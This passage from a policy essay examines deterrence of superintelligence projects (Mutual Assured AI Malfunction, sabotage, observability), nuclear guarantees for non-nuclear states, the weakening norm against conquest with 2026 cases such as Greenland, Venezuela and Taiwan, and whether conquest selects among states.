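A state without nuclear weapons could try to build them, but it may not have time. Pakistan began its weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after losing a war in which its eastern half became Bangladesh. It took more than a decade to become able to make a bomb. A state that tries this also risks a preventive attack, as happened to Iraq and Iran.

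Theft is much less dangerous than war, and a successful thief has less reason to fight. But stolen models may not be enough for China because it has fewer advanced chips to run them on, as Delaney notes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could no longer hope to steal its rivals' best models or disrupt their work. Better security at AI companies could therefore protect a lead but also remove a rival's most peaceful way to catch up.

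### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that cannot steal the technology might sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system based on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Mutual Assured Destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

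*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers one reason to want such a system. In a nuclear standoff, greater damage from retaliation makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper, a state that stays out of the AI race is no safer from a catastrophe its rival might cause, so making the catastrophe worse gives neither side a reason to wait. MAIM would give them a reason to wait, because racing would probably fail.

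Delaney reduces the argument to three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as its rival:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

He puts the first at about 70 per cent, the second at about 60 per cent given the first, and the third at about 60 per cent given the first two. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how much the proposal depends on both governments reacting as expected.

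Delaney also lists the attacks China might use, starting with hacking and untraceable damage to cables or power connections, then killing researchers, then missile strikes on data centres. The most extreme are nuclear, including explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will threaten sabotage anyway, and they argue that governments should make those threats more orderly. They want rivals to begin with mild attacks, discuss what would provoke stronger ones, and agree on inspections. They also advise against protecting AI projects in ways a rival would see as a serious escalation.

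### Whether a rival could see the danger coming

With spies and satellites, a state can count a rival's data centres more easily than it can judge what happens inside them. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and buildings are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold also fears a false alarm, in which Washington sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotages the service.

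Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance each year of reaching the dangerous stage. Suppose also that its opponent's spies would notice this 80 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. About three-quarters of their alarms would be false, so an opponent that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a project that was not yet dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argues that this is circular. A government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it would need a credible threat to get inspections in the first place.

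Arnold's objection is strongest if the breakthrough is small in scale. A project that ran huge numbers of AI researchers would probably need large data centres, so its rivals would have some warning unless they mistook the project for a commercial service.

### Whether sabotage would work

Developers keep copies of a model as they train it, so if a hacker corrupts one version, they can return to an earlier one. Copies stored elsewhere would also survive the destruction of a data centre. MIRI reports that in exercises where players took the roles of the American and Chinese governments, sabotage commonly slowed both sides' projects without stopping them, though games are weak evidence about real attacks.

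A copied model still needs chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these are the weak point. The largest data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and replacing their chips could take months or years. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, answers that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They disagree partly about the aim of an attack, because a much smaller one might usefully delay the programme even if it could not end it.

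An attack can also make the victim more determined. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme. A state whose AI project was attacked might likewise move it to many smaller, hidden sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage would be useful even then, because the leader would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would lose its milder steps, leaving only the threat of missile attack.

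### Where the red line lies

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence is effective partly because it is clear when a line has been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully autonomous AI research as the line for AI. MIRI objects that a leader could approach that line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, and that a state that waited until the research was fully autonomous might have too little time to respond.

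Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, and that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how much damage it would take. This is a fair reply when both sides recognise the forbidden act, as governments broadly would if one blacked out another's country, but they might disagree about whether a rival's latest model is a weapon.

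MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to detect, but drawing the line there would deprive the world of some benefits of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty containing a similar threat. The treaty's members could bomb a forbidden project, but only as a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and they would have to stop once they had removed the danger.

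### Protecting data centres instead

Work from 2026 often favours protection over sabotage. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, so neither side will face a single moment when it must attack or lose. He wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, hide and defend their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient and improving defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of AI progress.

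*AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that data centres serving military AI will become plausible targets, much as airfields and silos were in the Cold War. Protecting them would make a limited attack less attractive, which helps if progress is as slow as Mazarr expects. But if one side were about to gain a decisive lead, the same protection could persuade its rival that only a much larger attack would work.

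Most reports Mazarr has seen suggest that Chinese experts currently regard the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, severe disadvantage. No government has publicly adopted MAIM as policy.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios.

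Such a channel could help a government explain an accident before its rival mistook it for an attack. It does not solve the commitment problem, because neither side has accepted inspections or limits on its AI projects. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is also hard to verify, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would follow such a rule. A weaker state that was falling behind would have the most reason to automate its launch decisions.

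### Nuclear war without conquest

A large nuclear power should usually be able to deter conquest by adding launchers and decoys and dispersing more of its forces. It only has to keep the chance of devastating retaliation (*q*) above 0.7 per cent, the highest risk the conqueror in the earlier example could accept.

Faster launches also raise *q*, but they add a risk of accidental war even if nobody plans an attack. Suppose launch on warning gives each nuclear state that uses it a 0.1 per cent chance a year of starting a war by mistake. Over 50 years, the chance of such a war would be about 5 per cent with one such state and about 14 per cent with three. Nobody knows the true figures, but these show how a measure that prevents conquest could still make nuclear war more likely.

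Preventive attacks may be more dangerous, because the limit of 0.7 per cent applies only to a state that wants territory. A state that attacks data centres to avoid its own elimination might accept a much higher risk of retaliation. Such an attack seems unlikely in peacetime, when the state could use spying or deniable sabotage instead. It seems more plausible during a war over Taiwan, because fighting would already have begun and much of the world's supply of advanced chips would be at stake.

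A strong nuclear state that feared an AI-enabled rival would be more likely to end up in a nuclear war than under foreign rule. Its preparations would do little for countries it does not protect. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If they are right, a state with superior AI could win wars against everyone else without attacking its nuclear rivals.

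## Who protects states that have no nuclear weapons

Nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed having them. The other 184 depend largely on what outsiders would do if they were invaded. An ally might use nuclear weapons on their behalf, which raises *q* in the conquest condition. Other states might also impose sanctions, send weapons or join the fighting, which raises *T*.

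### Which states have a nuclear guarantee

Extended deterrence, a nuclear power's promise to protect an ally with its nuclear weapons, covers about 33 of the 184 states that have none. Of these 33, 29 are NATO members. The United States also promises nuclear protection to Japan, South Korea and Australia, and Russia promises it to Belarus. A few cases are unclear. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, for example, but the two governments have not said plainly whether it includes nuclear weapons. That leaves about 150 states without a nuclear guarantee, including Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Ukraine.

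Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil until the 1990s, though Moscow controlled their launch. It agreed to give them up in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders but did not promise to defend it.

In late 2026 the United States asked Russia to accept guarantees for Ukraine modelled on Articles 4 and 5 of the NATO treaty, according to UNIAN's *Trump's Special Representative Revealed Details of Negotiations to End the War*. Under Article 4, members consult when one feels threatened, and under Article 5 they treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But according to Averre (2026), in *Putin's Ukraine peace plan*, Russia's negotiators had gone back to the ideas in their demands of December 2021, which included keeping Ukraine out of NATO permanently. Russia's insistence on keeping Ukraine out suggests that it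 takes the alliance's promises at least somewhat seriously, although it also objects to NATO bases near its borders.

### Whether an ally would risk its own cities

A state that promises to defend an ally with nuclear weapons may have to risk its own cities to keep that promise. In 1961 French President Charles de Gaulle asked US President John F. Kennedy whether he would be ready to trade New York for Paris. De Gaulle doubted it, and France built its own nuclear arsenal.

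Guarantors try to make their promises to defend other countries more believable by stationing soldiers there. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that it was useful because an attack could kill American soldiers, and the United States could then hardly have stayed out of the war.

A guarantee can deter an attacker even if the attacker thinks the guarantor would probably break it. The conqueror in the earlier example could accept at most a 0.7 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, so a 1 per cent chance that the guarantor would retaliate would deter it. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, wrote similarly that 5 per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. A protected state that is not reassured may build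 its own bomb or give in to threats, even if its enemy would not have dared to attack.

Small seizures of territory are harder to deter with an ally's nuclear weapons. If Russia took only Narva, an Estonian border town where most people speak Russian, the chance of an American nuclear response might be close to zero, and Moscow would know it. Estonia needs conventional forces, its own or its allies', to protect Narva.

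A guarantor's commitment can also change. President Trump had considered withdrawing American troops from Europe, but said in late November 2026 that an agreement over Greenland had changed his thinking, according to Freedom Bunker's *They All Said This Couldn’t Be Done* (2026). Britain and France declared in July 2025 that they would both respond to any extreme threat to Europe. Their arsenals are far smaller than Russia's but could still do more damage than any territory in Europe would be worth to Moscow.

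### How Russia kept other armies out of Ukraine

A state with nuclear weapons can also use them to deter outsiders from helping a country it attacks. On the first day of the 2022 invasion, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences worse than any in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. NATO refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and President Biden said a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. But Biden had already ruled out sending American troops in December 2021, so Russia's arsenal probably did more to deter intervention than Putin's threats did.

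Russia was less successful at stopping arms deliveries. Western governments hesitated to send tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft, partly because they feared escalation and partly because stocks were low and crews needed training. They eventually sent all three. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Moscow responded by widening its published conditions for using nuclear weapons, but did not use any. Deterrence also restrained Russia. In the first years of the war, it did not attack the bases in Poland through which most of the weapons passed.

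The threats continued in November 2026. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said large conventional attacks on Russia could justify a pre-emptive nuclear strike, according to Adevărul's *Medvedev amenință din nou Occidentul cu armele nucleare*. He admitted the war had not yet created a direct need for one. Actualno reported that the Institute for the Study of War considered such statements nuclear blackmail meant to obstruct Western support for Ukraine.

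The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported that Medvedev claimed in early December that Russia could strike Britain, France and Germany first without any counterattack, because the Americans would hold back. He was responding to an unverified transcript of a call between the French and British leaders. His claim is not credible for Britain and France, whose submarines could retaliate without American help. It is a more effective threat against Germany, which has no nuclear weapons and relies on its allies.

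An aggressor's nuclear arsenal therefore lowers *T* for a non-nuclear victim, but not to zero. Ukraine received a great deal of help, but no coalition sent forces to expel Russia, as one did to expel Iraq from Kuwait.

### What AI would change for protectors

Governments often stay out of foreign wars because they don't want to lose soldiers. The United States left Somalia after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, and those deaths made it reluctant to intervene in Rwanda the following year. A protector that could send robots and uncrewed aircraft might help more often. This would make the most difference against an aggressor without nuclear weapons. Against Russia, the main fear was escalation, and robots destroying Russian forces would be just as likely to provoke a nuclear response as human soldiers would.

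Losing machines is easier to tolerate than losing people, however. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory attack because he thought killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. Two nuclear powers might therefore be able to destroy each other's drones over a third country without going to war.

The same tolerance would make robots a poor substitute for the Berlin garrison, because an aggressor could destroy a base full of machines and reasonably expect their owner to accept the loss. A protector that replaced its soldiers abroad with robots might be able to intervene more easily but have more trouble convincing anyone that it would.

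Automation would also help the aggressor. In the earlier example, the attacker's war losses were 30, and outside penalties above 12 would have deterred it. If robots halved those losses to 15, the penalties would have to exceed 27. Sanctions that were once enough to deter an attack might no longer be, and protectors would more often have to fight.

Protectors might also have less time to decide whether to intervene. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days, and the coalition took more than five months to begin its attack. The coalition could still drive Iraq out, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear aggressor could annex the territory it had taken and threaten to defend it as its own, as Russia does with Crimea. In war games that David Shlapak and Michael Johnson ran for RAND in 2014 and 2015, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. If AI let an attacker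 plan and coordinate such an invasion faster, protectors' troops would be useful only if they were already there.

Small states might respond by building defences that need no outside reinforcement. Ukraine had almost no navy in 2022, but it drove Russian warships out of the western Black Sea with missiles and remotely piloted boats. Estonia, which has an annual defence budget of more than $2 billion, could buy 200,000 small attack drones at $500 each for $100 million. With only about 1.4 million people, it would struggle to find enough pilots, so drones that could fly and find targets by themselves would help it more than they would help a large country.

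Such a state would still depend on whoever supplied its chips, software and satellite data. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025 to pressure its government. An attacker with much better AI might also jam or hack the drones. Cheap autonomous defence therefore looks much more reliable against a neighbour with similar technology than against a state with a decisive advantage.

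### Whether the norm against conquest is collapsing

Protectors are more likely to act if they agree that conquest is wrong. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal describes the norm against it as a pillar of the postwar order that "is now crumbling". She expects attempts to take whole states to remain rare for now, but thinks small seizures of disputed territory are more likely to damage the norm because other governments respond to them so weakly. She suggests that if Russia had attacked only the Donbas in 2022, it might have ended up with much the same territory and faced far less opposition.

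Fazal judges the norm against conquest partly by how governments justify breaking it, and this evidence is less bleak. Putin claims that Ukraine is not a real state, and Beijing claims that Taiwan has always been part of China. Rwanda's president denies using a rebel group to take land in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Leaders who deny breaking a rule still think that openly rejecting it would harm them.

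Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) are more worried about the United States. In *Might Unmakes Right*, they argue that Trump's threats to take territory by force challenge the ban on conquest, which they date to 1928. The UN Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use, so a threat can weaken the rule even if no invasion follows. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) describes three of the Security Council's five permanent members as seemingly willing to abandon the prohibition. Any of the five can veto a resolution against itself.

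China is unlikely to take over enforcing the norm against conquest soon. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi says China now puts its contest with the United States ahead of supporting the ban on annexation. Fazal thinks China might first take Taiwan and the islands it claims, then punish other states for conquest in its region.

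Votes at the United Nations suggest that support for Ukraine has weakened. In October 2022, 143 states voted to condemn Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions and five voted against. In February 2025, 93 supported a resolution calling on Russia to withdraw, and the United States was among the 18 that opposed it. The comparison is imperfect because the texts differed, and some governments may have abstained in 2025 to avoid complicating peace talks.

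Schultz doubts that one failure to protect a state will lead to many others. A government that sees Washington abandon Ukraine need not conclude that Washington would also let Venezuela take part of Guyana. American forces freed from Europe might even help deter an attack in Asia. The settled borders and regional agreements he describes would also remain. These are good reasons to doubt that borders everywhere will soon come into dispute. They are less reassuring about a great power with superior AI, which could attack a state even if all that state's neighbours were content with their borders.

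### Recognition of Russia's gains

Fazal argues that a ceasefire that left Russia in control of Ukrainian land without legal title would damage the norm against conquest less than a transfer that other states recognised. Russia has this kind of control over Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which most governments still regard as part of Georgia.

By early December 2026 the talks had produced neither a ceasefire nor a transfer of territory. In October The Economist reported that an American plan would create a demilitarised zone in the Donbas, according to Meduza. American negotiators then suggested redrawing the boundaries of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions along the front line, which would have let Moscow claim to control the whole Donbas while Ukraine kept the towns that Russia had failed to take. Kyiv refused, and Russia continued to demand about 5,180 square kilometres of the Donbas that it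 had not captured, according to Mondo's *Propao američki plan za Ukrajinu*.

Zelensky told European leaders that he would not recognise the occupation, whatever anyone in the United States decided, Interfax-Ukraine reported. His refusal preserves Ukraine's legal claim, but American recognition would still do harm, because the state that led the coalition to restore Kuwait would be accepting a conquest by another great power.

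### Greenland and Canada

Greenland governs most of its own affairs but belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. In January 2026 Trump wrote to Norway's prime minister that the world was not secure unless the United States had "complete and total control" of the island. The standoff over Greenland lasted for months, according to Sutherland's *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (2026). The American, Danish and Greenlandic leaders then signed a security agreement in September, which Denmark's parliament approved by 109 votes to none.

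Under an agreement with Denmark, the United States may now expand its space base at Pituffik and set up new defence areas elsewhere in Greenland. States outside NATO may not station forces there without the parties' consent, and their companies face limits on investing in sensitive industries, according to UA.News' *Trump stated that the U.S. had acquired Greenland for an indefinite period*. The parties reaffirm Danish sovereignty and recognise the Greenlanders' right to self-determination in the official text, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*. Trump nevertheless claimed on 4 December that America had "complete and total control of Greenland".

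The United States did not conquer or annex Greenland. The norm against conquest may have stopped Trump from going further, or he may have got what he wanted without having to govern the island. Denmark's position was unusually weak because the threat came from its main protector, and an American nuclear guarantee cannot protect an ally from the United States.

Canada has the same problem. Trump said in October 2026 that it would "end up being the 51st state" (Vanguard, *Canada will 'end up being US 51st state'*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke of outside pressure as he urged Albertans to vote to remain in Canada (Sutherland, *Carney Warns U.S. Is Trying to 'Break' Canada*, 2026). If a province freely chose to leave and then joined the United States, that would not be conquest, but military threats would make it harder to call the choice free. As of early December, the United States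 had not attacked Canada.

### Taiwan

Taiwan conducts its own foreign relations, but only about a dozen states recognise it. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a country, but American law requires it to provide Taiwan with the means to defend itself, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan Eyes Xi-Trump Talks, Seeks Continued US Military Support* (2026). American governments have usually left open whether they would fight for Taiwan. This uncertainty is meant to deter China without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence.

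In November 2026 Trump had still not approved a $14 billion package of American weapons for Taiwan, a large part of it air defence systems, Shorouk reported, citing Bloomberg. Beijing had reportedly threatened to cancel Xi's September visit to Washington if Trump approved the sale, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to the Chinese account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*. This is Washington's usual wording, but Beijing wants Washington to say that it "opposes" independence.

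American policy had therefore not formally changed, but the delay leaves Taiwan with fewer defences and may lead Beijing to conclude that American support is open to bargaining. Many governments could also treat an invasion as China's internal affair, much as they treated Azerbaijan's seizure of Nagorno-Karabakh. Any penalties from other countries would then depend less on the norm against conquest than on how much the United States, Japan and others wanted to keep China from controlling Taiwan and its chip plants.

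### Restraint among the strong

If today's rule against conquest fails, another rule may replace it. Goettlich finds that European empires took no colonial territory from one another by force between 1815 and 1914, while they conquered much of Africa and Asia. They accepted limits on how they treated each other but denied that the peoples they colonised had the same rights. In 1898, French and British expeditions met at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, and the French withdrew without a war.

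Goettlich therefore expects governments to change how they apply the ban on conquest, and thinks this is more likely than the ban disappearing completely. They might tolerate military control as long as nobody annexes the land. *Contemplating Conquest*, a survey experiment by Cavari, Efrat and Yair, suggests some voters already make this distinction. Israelis were more willing to support military control of the Syrian land their army seized in December 2024 than to support settling civilians there or annexing it.

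In a harsher scenario, nuclear powers would respect one another's territory and allies but stop objecting to what each did to weaker states nearby. Colonial history suggests this arrangement could keep peace among the strong powers for decades. Sanctions and outside military help would then protect few of the roughly 150 states without a nuclear guarantee. The survival of these states would depend mainly on how hard they were to defeat and rule.

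## Whether renewed elimination would select among states

If conquest became feasible again, strong states might annex their neighbours one after another, or they might control other states as clients without annexing them. Or one state might come to dominate all the rest. Only repeated annexation would resemble the pattern before 1945, when some states disappeared while many others kept competing.

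### Why a superior power may prefer clients

A state that annexes territory has to run its police, courts and schools. In a client state, local officials do this work, so the patron avoids most of the burden of holding the territory (*H*). Other governments also tolerate the arrangement more readily and impose lighter penalties, because the client remains a state in name (*T*). Fazal cites Vietnam, which invaded Cambodia in 1978 and installed a friendly government but claimed no territory beyond some contested islands.

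The patron gets less from a client government, which keeps part of the wealth and sometimes disobeys. In the earlier example, a territory worth 100 cost 120 to hold, so annexing it lost 20. If a client government there handed over only 40 but cost 10 to control, the patron would gain 30. If automated policing then cut the cost of direct rule to 30, the patron would gain 70 from annexation instead of 30 from the client. The preference for clients may therefore weaken as direct rule gets cheaper. But AI could also help a patron monitor a client's accounts and officials, and so take more without annexing the territory.

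### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom the United States had charged with narco-terrorism. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. According to Seelke's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*, Washington set out a plan for stabilisation, then economic recovery, then a political transition. The ruling party stayed in office, so the United States did not have to administer the country.

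The United States did take charge of Venezuela's oil money. Under an American order of 9 January, the proceeds go into US-controlled accounts, and the State and Treasury departments must approve each payment to Caracas, according to Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuelan Gov’t Claims Full Control of Oil Revenues as NABEP Operations Advance*. Shipments stopped to Cuba and to China, which had been the main buyer for a decade. In August President Trump announced a deal that gave Washington a majority stake in about 65 billion barrels of reserves, according to Guevara (2026), *Delcy Rodríguez Addresses Venezuelans Amidst Backlash Over U.S. Oil Deal*. ProPublica examined the agreement for one American-backed venture and found a 35 per cent US stake and an American majority on the board, according to Orinoco Tribune's *Jorge Rodríguez Says Venezuela Controls All Oil Revenues*.

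Venezuelan leaders deny that they have lost control of the oil or the revenue. A headline in Time's *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* (2026) contradicts them. Venezuela has not died by Fazal's criterion, since it still conducts foreign relations in its own name, but in oil and trade it looks much like a client. How long this will last is uncertain. Seelke reports that American officials have indicated that elections could take place in late 2027 or early 2028. An elected government might be harder to direct.

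Iran turned out differently. The United States and Israel went to war with it on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March (Gulf News, *Middle East conflict*). In June Mojtaba approved a deal to end the war, and the United States lifted its blockade of Iranian ports (The Straits Times, *Iran’s supreme leader says he approved deal as US lifts ports blockade*, 2026). By November the two sides were attacking each other again, Iran was demanding an end to a blockade of its ports, and neither side had clearly won (Hindustan Times, *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei orders officials to end ‘neither war nor peace’*). Nobody had seen or heard Mojtaba since March, so it was unclear whether he was giving orders (Berman, in *Iranian president*), but Iran's government kept refusing American terms.

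The attacker removed the ruler in both countries but found a successor willing to cooperate only in Venezuela. Better intelligence and weapons can help a state kill or capture a leader, but they can't supply a replacement who will obey a foreign government and keep control at home. A patron needs fewer collaborators than an occupier, but they must hold the top positions in government.

If client states became the usual outcome, patrons would eliminate governments more often than states. They would remove rulers who resisted and keep those who complied.

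### The argument from Waltz and Tilly

Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A state that neglects its defence risks conquest, much as a firm that keeps losing money goes out of business. Mearsheimer (2009) explains in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz relied on "the process of selection" instead of assuming that leaders act rationally. In this process, states that follow successful practices tend to rise and others "fall by the wayside". Successful practices also spread because states copy them. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Waltz add that he expected this copying to make states behave alike, but not to make their cultures or forms of government equally similar.

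Charles Tilly applied the idea to European history in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). As armies became larger and more expensive, rulers built administrations to collect more taxes and recruit more men. States that did this well took land from those that did not and used it to pay for more war. Tilly counted about 200 European states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. The count depends heavily on how one defines a state, and *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* puts the starting figure at up to 500.

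Tilly's account could meet all the conditions for selection. States differed in how well they could raise money and men, this ability helped them survive, and a conqueror extended its own administration over the land it took. But the number of states could also have fallen because royal families merged their lands by marriage and because some inheritance rules kept together territories that other rules would have divided. Hendrik Spruyt, another critic, accepts that states faced competition but argues that many survived through alliances and bargaining, without building stronger armies.

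### Badly placed or badly governed

If elimination worked as Waltz and Tilly suggest, weak states should have died much more often than strong ones. But Fazal found that power protected states only weakly, and that being a buffer between two rivals mattered more for their survival. However well a buffer governed itself, it could do little about its neighbours' fear of each other.

Lemke found much the same with his wider list, which includes unrecognised states. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of his book, strongly supports the finding about buffer states and adds that they lose wars more often. The book as a whole finds no relationship between a state's strength and its death. Gleditsch says its data still support the view that defeat in war raises the risk of death. Fighting ability may therefore matter once a war has begun.

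Valeriano and Van Benthuysen put more weight on territorial disputes, which they found reliably predict state death. Lemke tested disputes as a rival explanation and found no support for it. The disagreement matters for selection because a government can settle a dispute but cannot change its country's location. If disputes were the main danger, states that were good at compromise might be more likely to survive.

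Poland was badly placed and badly governed. For much of the eighteenth century a single member of its parliament could block any law, so the state could barely raise an army. In May 1791 Poland adopted a constitution that ended this veto. Russia invaded a year later, partly to reverse the reforms, and in 1793 Russia and Prussia took more of the country. Selection supposedly favours well-governed states, but Poland's first steps towards better government gave its neighbours a reason to act before it grew stronger.

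Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina and survived. It lost territory and centralised its government, but it also benefited from an 1896 agreement in which Britain and France promised to keep their troops out of its central region. This fits Fazal's exception for buffer states whose neighbours face some constraint.

These findings suggest that renewed annexation would first remove states in dangerous places, whatever their institutions. They do not prove that good government is useless, because the usual measures of power count soldiers, people and industry, and a badly run state can have plenty of all three.

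### What war did to states in early modern Europe

The best opposing evidence comes from an earlier period. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) matched 346 wars between states with maps of European borders at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790. It counted land as won by war only when the winner and the loser had fought on opposite sides.

Large states gained much more land in wartime than in peacetime, and those that had already gained land through war tended to gain more. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215, but this count misses most of the change because a tiny principality and France each count as one state. The chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9 to 23 per cent.

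Larger states were more likely to die overall, but many states ended peacefully, for example through dynastic unions. During wars, small states died far more often than large ones. Cederman and colleagues therefore conclude that war helped the great powers expand, but they find little support for a purely "Darwinian" process of conquest and absorption.

This conflicts with Fazal's finding less than it seems to. A state can lose territory repeatedly and still survive, so war may greatly enlarge the winners without eliminating many losers. The two studies also cover different centuries, and Fazal's includes Africa and Asia. Both are consistent with a world in which large states tend to grow larger and which states get absorbed depends on location.

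Better-administered states did not reliably gain more territory through war. The Habsburg and Russian empires gained the most before the French Revolution, although both were relatively backward and slow to replace local lords with their own officials. France, which governed more directly, gained less. An early advantage in size may have been enough to keep a state growing. An early advantage in AI could likewise enlarge whichever state had it, however that state treated its people.

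The trend also did not last. The chance of two places sharing a state peaked at about 37 per cent during the Second World War and fell to 17 per cent after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Nationalism created new states faster than conquest removed old ones. A new state often takes its institutions from its former ruler or from a country it admires, so the creation of states can undo the selection caused by eliminating others.

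### How slowly elimination would change states

Fazal's rate of one state death every three years, among roughly 65 states, is a risk of about 0.5 per cent per state per year. With today's number of states, the same risk would mean about one death a year.

Suppose half of today's 193 states have a trait that halves their risk of death, no new states form and nobody copies anyone. Elimination alone would then produce these results:

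| Average risk of death per year at the start | States left after 50 years | Share of survivors with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 151 | 54% |
| 2% | 74 | 66% |
| 5% | 21 | 85% |

At the estimated pre-1945 rate, 42 states would disappear in 50 years, and the share with the trait would rise only from 50 to 54 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take more than 650 years. The true rate may have been several times higher, but even at 2 per cent a year the share would rise only modestly. If elimination were fast enough to transform states within a lifetime, very few states would remain.

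Counting states may understate the effect of selection, because a conqueror can impose its institutions on everyone it absorbs. But if one average-sized state were conquered each year, only about half a per cent of the world's land would change hands annually. The change would be much faster if the conquered states were large.

States copy one another far more quickly than elimination could select among them. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 with an army of conscripts and trained reservists. Austria-Hungary adopted general conscription in 1868 and France in 1872. Russia, which had not fought Prussia, followed in 1874. Within eight years of Austria's defeat, three great powers had changed how they raised armies, and none had been eliminated. If the recent gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models is a guide, AI spreads even faster.

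Waltz recognised that deaths alone could not select among states. He wrote in 1979 that states die much less often than firms, and that he would bet on states, including the Soviet Union (which dissolved in 1991) and perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM.

### How fear changes states that survive

Governments can prepare for an attack before any neighbouring state has been eliminated. Several governments near Russia did so, although Russia had not eliminated any recognised state. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Lithuania restored conscription in 2015 and Sweden decided to do so in 2017. Latvia followed in 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland and Sweden also ended decades of military non-alignment and joined NATO.

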